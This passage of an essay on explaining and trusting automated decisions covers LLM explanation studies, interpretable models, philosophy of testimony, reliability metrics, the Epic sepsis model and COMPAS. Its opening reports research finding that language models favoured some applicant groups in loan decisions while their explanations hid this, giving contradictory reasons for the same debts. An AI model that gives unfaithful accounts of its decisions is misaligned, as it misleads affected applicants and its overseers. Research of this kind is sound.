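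On the 2,500 synthetic loan applications, five of the seven models favoured women by about 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points, and their explanations didn't mention this. Three favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English, by up to 4.8 points. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often than others. For two applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, one of its explanations described the applicant's debts as too high and the other described them as acceptable. A refused applicant who read the first explanation would have learned only about the debts.

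These effects are small, and Arcuschin and colleagues point out that not every unmentioned factor is illegitimate. Their method found 85% of the hidden biases when they secretly instructed a model to be biased, so it could miss some factors. It also needed thousands of altered applications, which no single applicant could produce.

Models differ in how much their answers depend on the reasoning they write. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, a 2026 study of 16 models, found that for most general-purpose models fewer than 18% of the written steps were necessary for the answer. For OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained to reason, the figure was 74% to 88% on five of six tasks. The tasks, which included maths problems and judging the tone of reviews, did not involve decisions about people. Even reasoning that a model needs can be incomplete. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes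 cases in which nobody could have predicted a model's action from its written reasoning. Faithfulness is also difficult to measure, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests don't suit the explanations language models give of themselves.

An agency can avoid part of the problem by letting fixed rules decide and using a language model only to write the letter explaining the decision. Arunkumar V tested 20 models on this task, with rules for food assistance, student aid, public housing and access to computer systems. He counted an explanation as useful if some change to the facts it mentioned would reverse the refusal. One model told a family with too many assets only about the assets. This was true, but changing the assets alone would not have reversed the refusal.

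When a refusal had several reasons, the five commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, gave useful explanations 92% to 99% of the time. The smallest open models did so 23% to 70% of the time. With four or more independent reasons, the commercial models' average fell to 84%. Whether an explanation gave a true reason did not predict whether it was useful in such cases. Asking for every applicable rule helped the weaker models considerably.

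The measure is generous, because an explanation counts as useful even if it doesn't say what to change. In a further test, 13 mostly small models addressed the applicant directly, and Arunkumar V applied exactly the changes they suggested, which reversed the refusal in 8% to 56% of cases. Without access to the rules, one strong open model's share of useful explanations fell from 97% to 58%, and from 100% to 15% for public housing. So if an agency has a language model explain a decision by a system the model can't inspect, the agency is likely to send out plausible guesses.

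### Models that people can read

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that institutions should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use readable ones instead. If an explanation matched a model in every case, it could replace the model. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong about some cases. A points table or a short list of rules avoids this problem because the explanation is the calculation itself.

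Institutions often reply that readable models are less accurate. Rudin disputes this for data such as income, debts and past convictions. In one of her examples, three short rules using age, sex and number of previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, the secret tool used to assess Eric Loomis. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite several other studies in which simple models matched complex ones, and Mattioli and colleagues call the trade-off between readability and accuracy disputed. But Fernandes Machado and Huang expect insurers to keep complex pricing models because these perform better. Any loss of accuracy probably depends on the task, and Rudin's claim is less plausible for images or free text, where a single pixel or word means little.

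A readable model might be worth some loss of accuracy. Suppose an opaque model makes 9,000 mistakes in 100,000 decisions and a readable one makes 10,000. If the mistakes are equally serious, fewer remain with the readable model only if people correct over 1,000 more of its mistakes than of the opaque model's. The apartment experiments give some reason to doubt that they would, since participants who could see the whole calculation were worse at catching its largest error. But a loan applicant who has the points table and her own data can at least recalculate her score and work out every change that would get her the loan.

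## The case for trusting a proven record

A bank that keeps an opaque model can still defend it by pointing to its results, as it does in the record letter. Philosophers who think such evidence can be enough to justify trust usually start with how we trust people. Most of us accept a doctor's diagnosis or a stranger's directions without checking how the speaker knows. Philosophers call this learning from testimony.

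### Why people believe what others tell them

Hume argued in *Of Miracles* (1748) that we trust witnesses only because experience has shown that reports usually match the facts. Trust should therefore vary with experience. A hundred observations against fifty leave us in doubt, but a hundred against one give us fairly strong assurance. Hume also listed reasons for suspicion, such as witnesses who contradict each other, have a stake in what they claim, or speak too hesitantly or too vehemently. The record letter is close to what he wanted because it counts past cases.

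Thomas Reid, his contemporary, thought that trust comes first. In *An Inquiry into the Human Mind*, he argued that people naturally tend to tell the truth and have a matching tendency to believe what they hear, which he called the principle of credulity. He thought children believe everything at first and learn caution later. *Refining Reid's principle of credulity* restates this principle as a rule to accept what others assert, which people learn to override in various circumstances.

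The Australian philosopher C. A. J. Coady defended default trust in his 1992 book *Testimony*. He argued that nobody has personally checked enough reports to establish that people are generally reliable, and that most checking itself relies on someone else's word, as when a reader looks up a date in an encyclopaedia.

In *Against Gullibility* (1994), Elizabeth Fricker argues against trusting speakers by default. She holds that a hearer should monitor the speaker for signs of insincerity or incompetence. The hearer need not investigate deliberately, but must be alert enough to notice if something is wrong. This is difficult with a machine, because a credit score has no tone of voice to monitor and a language model can write just as fluently when it is wrong.

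These philosophers disagree about where trust starts, but on all their views, evidence about the speaker matters. In *Experts* (2001), Goldman imagines someone sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed, listening to a person nearby describe the passing traffic. He may be entitled to believe the descriptions, but not once he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded.

### Choosing between experts

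Alvin Goldman is the best-known defender of reliabilism, which he set out in a 1979 paper. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, as good eyesight in daylight does and wishful thinking doesn't. On this view, people don't need to know how their eyes work to be justified in believing what they see.

His 2001 paper takes up a harder case, in which two experts disagree and a layperson has to choose between them. Goldman identifies five sources of evidence:

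- the arguments each expert gives;
- whether other experts agree;
- what others who can judge expertise think of them, including their formal qualifications;
- their interests and biases;
- their track records.

A layperson often can't tell whether an expert's premises are true. She may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, which is some evidence of greater expertise. But a skilled debater can create the same impression. Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of the five kinds he considers.

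Goldman argues that a layperson can check an expert's track record without being an expert herself, because some claims become easy to check later. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will know. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must have knowledge that others lack. Similarly, a car owner who can't diagnose a fault can see that the car runs again after the repair.

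Goldman adds that many expert questions have so many possible answers that success is unlikely to be luck. A doctor, for example, chooses among thousands of medicines. A system that only sorts people into two groups has an easier task, so a high score may mean little. In the bar exam experiment, predicting that everyone would pass was more accurate than the model.

Some decisions also never become easy to check. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, but no later event shows how many hours of home care Bradley Ledgerwood needed. An agency can compare an algorithm's answer with the judgment of nurses, but that record measures only agreement with nurses, who may also be wrong.

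### From experts to machines

The case for trusting an opaque system on its record can be set out in four steps:

1. People are often right to accept what an expert tells them, even if they can't follow the expert's reasoning.
2. What makes this right is evidence that the expert is reliable.
3. An opaque system can supply evidence of reliability too.
4. People can therefore be right to accept an opaque system's output without an explanation.

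Hardly anyone denies the first step, since modern life would be impossible otherwise. The philosopher John Hardwig pointed out in the 1980s that even scientists depend on colleagues whose work they can't check, and called such trust blind. Goldman replies that it need not be blind. A patient who doesn't know her doctor's reasons for a diagnosis can still have her own reasons to think they are good.

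Reid and Coady would object to the second step, because they think trust can begin without such evidence. Their view gives little reason to trust a new scoring system, however. Reid's default trust depends on a human tendency to tell the truth, and nobody can presume that software shares it. Default trust also lapses when the hearer has a reason for doubt, as an applicant does if she knows the bank's data are out of date.

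A more serious problem with the second step is that human experts offer more than a record. Yaojun, the vegan with thalassaemia, could tell a doctor about his blood disorder, and a competent doctor would reconsider. The hospital's model has no field for the disorder. Even if the doctor and the model were right equally often, he would have more reason to accept the doctor's answer, because it would account for what is unusual about him.

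Medicine strongly supports the third step. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieves pain. They still don't fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. Patients were right to take these drugs because there was good evidence that they worked. London argues that medical explanations have often been incomplete or wrong, so a well-tested result can deserve more confidence than a plausible account of the mechanism. He wants regulators to require careful testing for a specific task and not to put explanations ahead of accuracy.

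The history of heart medicine supports trusting a proven record. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats can precede sudden death. The explanation made sense, but a large trial found in 1989 that patients on two of these drugs died more often than patients on a placebo.

London's comparison fits some automated decisions better than others. Aspirin's chemistry stays the same, whereas a credit model that worked before a recession may fail during one. A new drug usually has to pass controlled trials before doctors may prescribe it, but most scoring systems face no such requirement. The patient takes aspirin for her own benefit and can stop if it doesn't help, while the loan applicant is harmed by mistakes in a system that the bank chose for its own purposes.

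Even a sound argument for the fourth step would justify only believing a prediction, not a particular response to it. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, describe software that predicts whether a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection. One doctor might give antibiotics immediately, while another might wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the prediction and put safety first, so the prediction's reliability doesn't settle what they should do. In the same way, someone can accept that 18% of borrowers with a given score default and still think the bank should lend to them.

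### Computational reliabilism

Juan Durán has developed the third step into a theory called computational reliabilism. It holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. An algorithm is reliable if it produces true outputs most of the time, where "true" means accurate enough for the purpose. Durán means a tendency that extends to suitable cases that haven't come up yet, so a system that has only been lucky may have an excellent record without being reliable.

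Nobody can observe a tendency directly, so Durán looks for three types of evidence that a system is reliable. The first is technical performance, including tests against known results, the quality of the data and the history of similar methods. The second is how well the system fits established science and expert knowledge. The third is scrutiny by a wider community, which debates the results and tries to replicate them.

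Durán illustrates them with BenevolentAI, a system that used existing knowledge about genes, diseases and drugs to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for Covid-19. Other researchers then warned that the drug could leave some patients open to other viral infections, and the team that made the finding largely accepted the concern. Durán thinks this debate was part of what made the system's results trustworthy, because it clarified when people could rely on them.

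Durán's theory requires more than a good score. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photos to distinguish criminals from non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a common measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had evidently found some real difference between the two sets of photos. Durán nevertheless denies that the network's result could justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal. Criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and the network used no knowledge of either. The data scientists Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West suspected that it had learned to recognise the faint smiles in the published examples of non-criminals.

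Durán's verdict seems right, but it weakens the case for a letter that gives only the system's record. To judge whether the features a system uses make scientific sense, someone has to know what those features are, and that is already part of an explanation. The loan applicant can't make this judgment from a default rate.

Another difficulty is that rare mistakes can be terrible. The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that a few egregious errors can be reason enough to stop trusting an algorithm. Durán's lecture slides, *Hacia una epistemología de algoritmos*, summarize his reply, which defends reliabilism by setting out conditions meant to prevent such errors. He thereby concedes that the error rate isn't all that matters. A benefits system that is right 99.9% of the time can't be trusted on that figure alone if it occasionally stops all care for someone who can't eat unaided.

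### Does an explanation need justifying too?

Durán also argues that explanations can't provide the grounds for trust that their supporters want. Suppose a bank uses a second program to explain its opaque model, and the program produces a chart that attributes most of the refusal to high card use. Durán and Jongsma ask why anyone should believe the chart. The second program may also be opaque, and it could leave out an important variable. If the bank uses a third program to explain the second, the same question arises. They conclude that transparency moves the problem from the model to whatever explains it, and that people have to rely on evidence of reliability at some point.

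This regress is a good objection to accepting an explanation merely because it looks convincing. It doesn't apply to a short points table, which needs no second program to explain it. It is also weaker against counterfactual explanations, because someone can enter the altered data and see whether the result changes.

Reliabilists face a similar regress. A test shows that a system is reliable only if the test data are correct and the testers are competent, and those claims need support too. A strict reliabilist could reply that a belief is justified as long as the process that produced it is reliable, whether or not anyone can prove it. But Durán wants people to be able to point to indicators of reliability, so he can't fully avoid the demand for reasons. He and Jongsma accept transparency as one indicator among several. Explanations and records then support each other, and neither has to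 justify trust on its own.

### Which process has the record?

Reliabilism has a difficulty that Earl Conee and Richard Feldman named the generality problem in 1998. Every belief results from a process that belongs to many types, and these types can have different success rates. Suppose a bank's system is right about 90% of all applicants, 70% of those with short credit histories and 60% of those with short histories who recently moved to the country. A refused applicant in all three groups could say the process was 90%, 70% or 60% reliable. If the bank described her so precisely that she was the only member of her group, the rate would be 0% or 100%.

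One reply, from the philosopher James Beebe, is to divide the group further only when doing so changes the success rate. Recent migration matters here because it lowers the rate from 70% to 60%. Month of birth doesn't matter if people born in March have the same rate as everyone else in the group. The rule is sensible, but the bank can apply it only to differences it has recorded and has enough cases to measure. Yaojun's blood disorder would change the success rate, but the hospital's data don't show who has it.

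Human experts have the same problem, since a good general practitioner may be poor at recognising rare diseases, but this doesn't help the applicant decide which figure to use. Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable in one place and not another. He cites Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its answers matched or came close to the local doctors' best diagnoses. A bank's evidence would have the same weakness if it quoted a supplier's results from another country.

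The process also includes the person who reads the output. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) discusses a rescue robot whose screen labels an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator may take this as certain, while a developer knows that the software can be wrong. The same label can therefore lead to a reliable belief in one person and an unreliable one in another. If loan officers treat a score of 540 as proof that someone won't repay, the software's good record doesn't make their beliefs reliable.

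### Reasons a person can reach

Schmidt and Blatt also object that computational reliabilism doesn't specify how often a system must be right. They argue that the threshold should rise with the stakes, and borrow a well-known example from philosophy. A man who wants to make a deposit sees a long queue at his bank on Friday and decides to come back on Saturday, because he remembers that it is open then. Most people would say he knows the bank will be open if little depends on the deposit, but would want him to check if a delay would be disastrous.

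Some philosophers reply that the stakes affect only what he should do, not what he knows. On either view, an agency should have stronger evidence before it uses an algorithm to cut a disabled person's care than a shop needs before it uses one to recommend a film.

Schmidt and Blatt's main objection is that a reliable system may produce true beliefs, but its reliability gives people no guidance if they can't tell that it is reliable. To rely on a system responsibly, people need reasons that are available to them. Most affected people can't assess software, so Schmidt and Blatt would give that job to certifiers. The certifiers would test systems against recognised standards, remain open to public criticism, and report whether the systems and the people using them are reliable enough.

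Schmidt and Blatt would also give certifiers a "construction model" that lists the system's main parts and design choices, the problems its developers expect, and what they have done about them. Their proposal therefore still requires some transparency, although the person affected by a decision may never see this information. Schmidt and Blatt also doubt that evidence of reliability can replace explanations in every sensitive use.

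Durán could accept much of this, because his third type of indicator already includes outside scrutiny. The objection adds a practical condition. Even a perfect test report from the bank can justify the applicant's trust only if she has access to it, or to someone whose word about it she has reason to accept.

### Testimony or an instrument reading?

A thermometer can give correct readings for twenty years without telling anyone anything in Richard Moran's sense of the word. In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), Moran argues that telling involves more than supplying evidence. A photograph of a railway timetable is evidence that a train leaves at nine, but a friend who says so also takes responsibility for its being true. Edward Hinchman, in *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005), similarly describes telling as an invitation to trust the speaker. If the speaker was careless, the listener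 can blame her as well as feel disappointed.

On this view, a credit score is an instrument reading, because the scoring system can't give its word, apologise or make amends. Some philosophers allow for an attitude between trust and reliance, such as the "quasi-trust" that Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller think people can have in instruments they expect to work properly. Language models make the boundary harder to see because they produce sentences that look like assertions. But producing a sentence doesn't make a model responsible for it, so somebody else still has to answer for what it says.

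For the loan applicant, the testimony most obviously comes from the bank, which reads the score and then tells her that she is too great a risk. Even if the score isn't testimony, the refusal letter is, and a court can hold the bank to what it writes.

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, doubts that such responsibility can be complete. She starts from the widely held view that science depends on trust between people who can answer for their work. A biologist who doesn't understand her microscope can rely on it because she trusts the engineers who do. With many AI systems, there is no such person, because even the developers can't follow how the system reaches its results. Koskinen describes a printed sticker that made image classifiers identify almost any scene as a toaster. The researchers who designed the sticker could show that it worked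 but couldn't fully explain why.

Koskinen says Durán's theory describes how scientists actually use such systems but doesn't distinguish relying on a tool from trusting someone who is responsible for it. She also considers the reply that human minds are opaque too. Scientists can't observe every step of their own thinking, but they are expected to offer a public justification that others can examine separately. When they rely on an opaque system, they may have no comparable justification to offer.

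A drug company could take responsibility for aspirin before anyone understood how it worked, because it could test the drug, warn about side effects and compensate people the drug harmed. A bank can make similar commitments about a credit-scoring system. It can also take responsibility for the cut-off score, which determines how many good borrowers it refuses to avoid one default.

Koskinen's objection is stronger for rules the model learns during training. A system may learn to treat a short address history as a serious warning sign, although nobody decided that it should. The bank can accept liability for the result, but it can't honestly say that someone considered this rule and found it fair.

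### Taking someone's word for the record

People who use a forecast every day can build up their own record of its accuracy. Someone with a weather app finds out each evening whether it rained, and a bank finds out whether thousands of loans are repaid. But an applicant who is refused a loan sees only one decision, and she can't learn whether it was correct because she never gets the chance to repay.

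She therefore has to take someone's word for the record. The bank supplies the default rate, and she has probably never heard of the auditor who confirmed it. The record was supposed to replace reasoning she couldn't follow, but she can't check the bank's or the auditor's work either. Goldman concedes that laypeople only occasionally know an expert's track record. A juror, for instance, can't leave the courtroom to investigate the witnesses. Goldman suggests that experts whose records laypeople have verified can vouch for others, but this helps only if the chain starts with someone whose success ordinary people could see.

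The applicant can use Goldman's other sources of evidence to assess the auditor, for example by asking who paid for the audit. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies funded by non-profits but only 5% of those funded by drug companies. The gap doesn't prove bias, because companies may have chosen to fund research on more promising drugs, but it is still a reason to prefer an auditor who doesn't depend on the bank for future work.

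Agreement among several auditors is worth less than it seems if they aren't independent. Let *H* be the claim that the bank's record is accurate. If one auditor has already confirmed it, a second confirmation adds evidence only if

P(second confirms | first confirms and *H* is true) > P(second confirms | first confirms and *H* is false).

Suppose the applicant initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the record is accurate. Each auditor confirms 90% of accurate records and 30% of inaccurate ones. After the first confirmation, the probability rises to 75%. If the second auditor has done separate tests, with errors unrelated to the first auditor's, it rises to 90%. If the second simply signs whatever the first has signed, it stays at 75%, and ten more such signatures would make no difference. A supplier's test report, a bank's summary of it and a consultant's review of the summary may likewise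 amount to one piece of evidence. The applicant would have to know how the supplier, bank and consultant each worked to notice this.

She also has to trust the bank when it sends a letter giving its reasons, but she can check at least some of those reasons against her own life. But she couldn't tell from what she knows about herself if the true default rate were 12% or 30% instead of 18%. Her best evidence may be the auditor's public record, particularly if it includes reports that embarrassed the institutions that had to open their files.

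## How a track record is measured and what it leaves out

An auditor can confirm that a system is usually right only after someone has decided what to count. The same results can look excellent or poor depending on the measure, and some mistakes may never appear in any data.

### Measuring one fraud detector

Suppose a benefits agency runs a fraud detector on 10,000 claimants, 200 of whom are cheating. The detector flags 180 of the cheats, but also 490 of the 9,800 honest claimants.

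| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Honest | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all results that are right. The detector is right about 180 cheats and 9,310 honest claimants, so its accuracy is 94.9%. A detector that never flagged anyone would have a higher accuracy, 98%, because it would be right about all 9,800 honest claimants.

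The false positive rate is the share of honest claimants whom the detector flags, here 490 of 9,800, or 5%. The false negative rate is the share of cheats it misses, here 20 of 200, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged people who are cheating, here 180 of 670, or 27%, which means the other 73% are innocent. Precision is low because there are 49 honest claimants for every cheat, so 5% of the honest claimants (490) far outnumber 90% of the cheats (180).

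An honest claimant needs the false positive rate to know her risk of being falsely accused, which is one in twenty. An official reviewing a flagged file needs the precision, which is low enough that the person flagged is probably innocent. They can't work out either figure from the 94.9%.

Calibration is a measure for systems that give probabilities. Suppose the detector gives 620 of the flagged people a 25% chance of cheating and the other 50 a 50% chance. These scores are well calibrated if about 155 people in the first group and 25 in the second are cheating. The 18% in the record letter is a figure of this type. Good calibration isn't enough by itself, because a system that gave all 10,000 claimants a 2% chance of cheating would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help distinguish the cheats from the honest claimants.

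Researchers therefore often report the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen cheat a higher score than a randomly chosen honest person. Guessing would score 0.5. The AUC doesn't depend on where the agency sets its cut-off, which makes it convenient for comparing systems but means it doesn't show how many innocent people the agency will flag. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend or miss a court date. They cite AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for six tools that courts use before trial, and note that very few studies report calibration.

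### What a small sample can prove

If an agency checks 300 decisions and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%. When a system is wrong in a share *p* of cases and its errors are independent, the chance of finding none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For an error rate of 1% and 300 cases, this is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So about one in twenty such checks would find no errors in a system that makes 1,000 wrong decisions in every 100,000.

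Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If an event doesn't occur in *n* cases, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from 0 to about 3/*n*. Ruling out an error rate above 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 cases without an error.

Records for small groups are much weaker. If 50 of the 300 people had recently moved to the country, the same perfect result is consistent with an error rate of 6% among them. If only 12 of those also had short credit histories, it is consistent with a rate of about 22% among those 12. This makes the generality problem worse in practice, because groups that resemble the applicant more closely are smaller, so their records provide weaker evidence.

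A perfect record also depends on how hard anyone looked for errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises them to ask how carefully investigators looked for harm whenever a drug trial reports none. An agency that learns about its mistakes only from appeals may have found none because nobody appealed.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

To fill in the whole table for its fraud detector, the agency would have to investigate all 10,000 claimants. It would more likely investigate only the 670 who were flagged, and so would find the 490 false alarms but not the 20 cheats the detector missed.

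A lender finds out which of its borrowers default, but not which of the applicants it refused would have repaid. Its track record therefore leaves out the mistakes that hurt applicants. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Lenders commonly test a new credit score on people they accepted in the past. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, explain that this makes the score look better than it is, because an earlier score had already removed the riskiest applicants. They could check this with unusually good data from a lender that had approved some small loans at random. Training the score on guesses about how refused applicants would have behaved helped only modestly. Correcting the estimate of the score's performance helped more, and raised profits by about 8% when the lender used the corrected estimate to decide how many people to accept.

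The gap is especially hard to fill when staff use information that the system doesn't record. In an example from Kozodoi and colleagues, a lender refuses people with a court judgment for debt even if they have a good score. The lender then can't use accepted applicants with the same score to estimate how the refused ones would have repaid.

The record letter has this problem too. If the bank refuses everyone with the applicant's score, it can only know their 18% default rate from earlier loans to such people or from exceptions it made. If loan officers made exceptions for people with good references, the default rate for a typical applicant with that score is probably higher than 18%.

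Researchers can sometimes learn about refused applicants from their other debts. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) tracked whether mortgage applicants fell behind on other loans within two years, which was possible because more than 90% of them had at least one other loan product on their credit report. Refused applicants fell behind more often than accepted ones. But someone who struggles with a car loan might still have paid the mortgage first.

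A lender could get better evidence by approving a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse. If the bank lent $1,000 each to 200 people with the applicant's score, 36 of them defaulted, and it lost half of each defaulted loan, it would lose $18,000 before counting its earnings on the other 164 loans.

### Populations that change and targets that mislead

A test predicts future performance only if future cases resemble the test cases, as Huang and Grote point out. Suppose the agency moves its fraud detector to another benefit, where only 10 of 10,000 claimants cheat. Even if the detector still catches 90% of cheats and flags 5% of honest people, it will flag 9 cheats and about 500 honest claimants. Its precision falls from 27% to less than 2%, although the software is the same. Its error rates would probably change too, because some of the patterns it learned may not hold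 for the new claimants.

A system can also have a good record at predicting the wrong thing. Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit a crime, but the data show only whether he was arrested or convicted again. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that many crimes go unreported, and that the recorded number depends partly on police resources. They therefore have more confidence in studies that predict missed court dates. If two men commit the same offence but the police catch only the one who lives in a heavily patrolled area, a tool that rated him high-risk and the other low-risk will be counted as right about both.

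More testing against the same data can't reveal that the recorded outcome is a poor substitute for what the institution cares about. Someone has to question the choice of outcome, as researchers did with a health algorithm that used the cost of care to measure how ill patients were.

### The Epic sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital records software, released a model that warned staff which patients were likely to develop it. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

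Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and reported an AUC of 0.63 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, the group a warning could have helped most.

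In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the gap. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a doctor or nurse intervened. The model could therefore do well by predicting what staff had already noticed. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores calculated after staff intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis wasn't the one that mattered to patients. Other outside tests of this first version produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

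Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. This time, the results supported Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86.

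Most alarms were still false. When the researchers set the alarm to catch 60% of sepsis cases, its precision ranged from 13% to 26%. The alarm threshold needed to catch that many cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alarms. At Michigan, the good AUC doesn't cover the 30% of sepsis patients the test excluded because they fell ill within the first hour, before they had the blood count that the model needs for a reliable score.

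By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old one. A patient who read about the 2026 results would have to find out which version her hospital had.

### Decisions that change the outcome

An alert may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and a blood culture. In the 2026 test, those orders were part of the definition of sepsis, so an alert could make itself more likely to be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they found no change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the hospitals switched models, which suggests the effect was small.

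A more serious version of the problem can lead to deaths without damaging the record. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with late-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, it decides to treat only those a model predicts will live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore withholds treatment from the patients it would help more, and their early deaths match the model's predictions.

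Suppose there are 100 patients with each type of tumour. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 50 patients with fast-growing tumours and 70 with slow-growing ones survive for six months. The hospital then stops treating the fast-growing tumours, and only 30 of those patients survive. Twenty more people have died, but the model's AUC has risen from 0.60 to 0.70 because its predictions now better separate the patients who survive from those who die.

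Conversely, a useful model can appear to get worse. If doctors treat the patients it flags and prevent the illness, its warnings look like false alarms. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a model well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it hasn't changed any outcomes, and so has been useless for deciding on treatment.

Refusals can create a lasting version of this loop. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hospital that denies a form of life support to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. More of these patients then die, which seems to confirm the prediction. If the treatment later improves, the hospital won't find out that it could now save such patients. A lender may create a similar loop by charging people with low credit scores more interest, since higher payments are harder to keep up.

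### COMPAS and the limits of equal treatment

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica tested COMPAS, the risk score in the Loomis case, on defendants in Broward County, Florida. It counted a score of 5 or more out of 10 as a prediction that the person would reoffend, then checked who was arrested for a new offence within two years. The results come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, except the rearrest rates, which are calculated from its counts.

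| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

COMPAS's predictions were correct for 65% of defendants, while rating everyone as low-risk would have been correct for 55%. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a higher-risk score, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased. The company behind the tool, now called Equivant, objected in its *Response to ProPublica* that these figures ignored the different base rates, meaning the share of each group who reoffend. It argued that the score was fair because a higher-risk rating meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups.

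Both sides had described the data correctly. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why their two standards conflict. If *p* is the base rate, PPV the precision, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate, then

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting people. The tool correctly flags a share *p*(1 − FNR) of the whole group. For each person it flags correctly, it wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV others. Multiplying the two gives the share of the whole group that it wrongly flags, and dividing by 1 − *p* gives the share of those who don't reoffend that it wrongly flags.

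Suppose a tool has a precision of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% for both groups. If 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffend, the formula gives false positive rates of 42% and 26%, respectively. To lower the rate for Black defendants to 26% at the same precision, the tool would have to miss 63% of Black reoffenders, compared with 40% of white ones.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores in general. They consider three conditions:

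- the score is well calibrated within each group;
- people who will reoffend have the same average score in both groups;
- people who won't reoffend also have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and it can come close to meeting all three only if one of those conditions nearly holds. Kleinberg and colleagues add that this also applies to risk estimates made by people, so replacing COMPAS with a judge wouldn't remove the conflict.

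The theorem doesn't show that the disparity is harmless, which standard a court should prefer, or why the base rates differ. If the police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, part of the gap between 51% and 39% is due to policing. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the data behind the published rates included too many reoffenders, and that correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction changes precision but hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

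For a defendant who won't reoffend, the false positive rate matters more than precision. A court that publishes only the precision for each group could truthfully report nearly equal figures even if such a defendant's risk of a wrong rating depended heavily on his race.

### Comparison with human decision-makers

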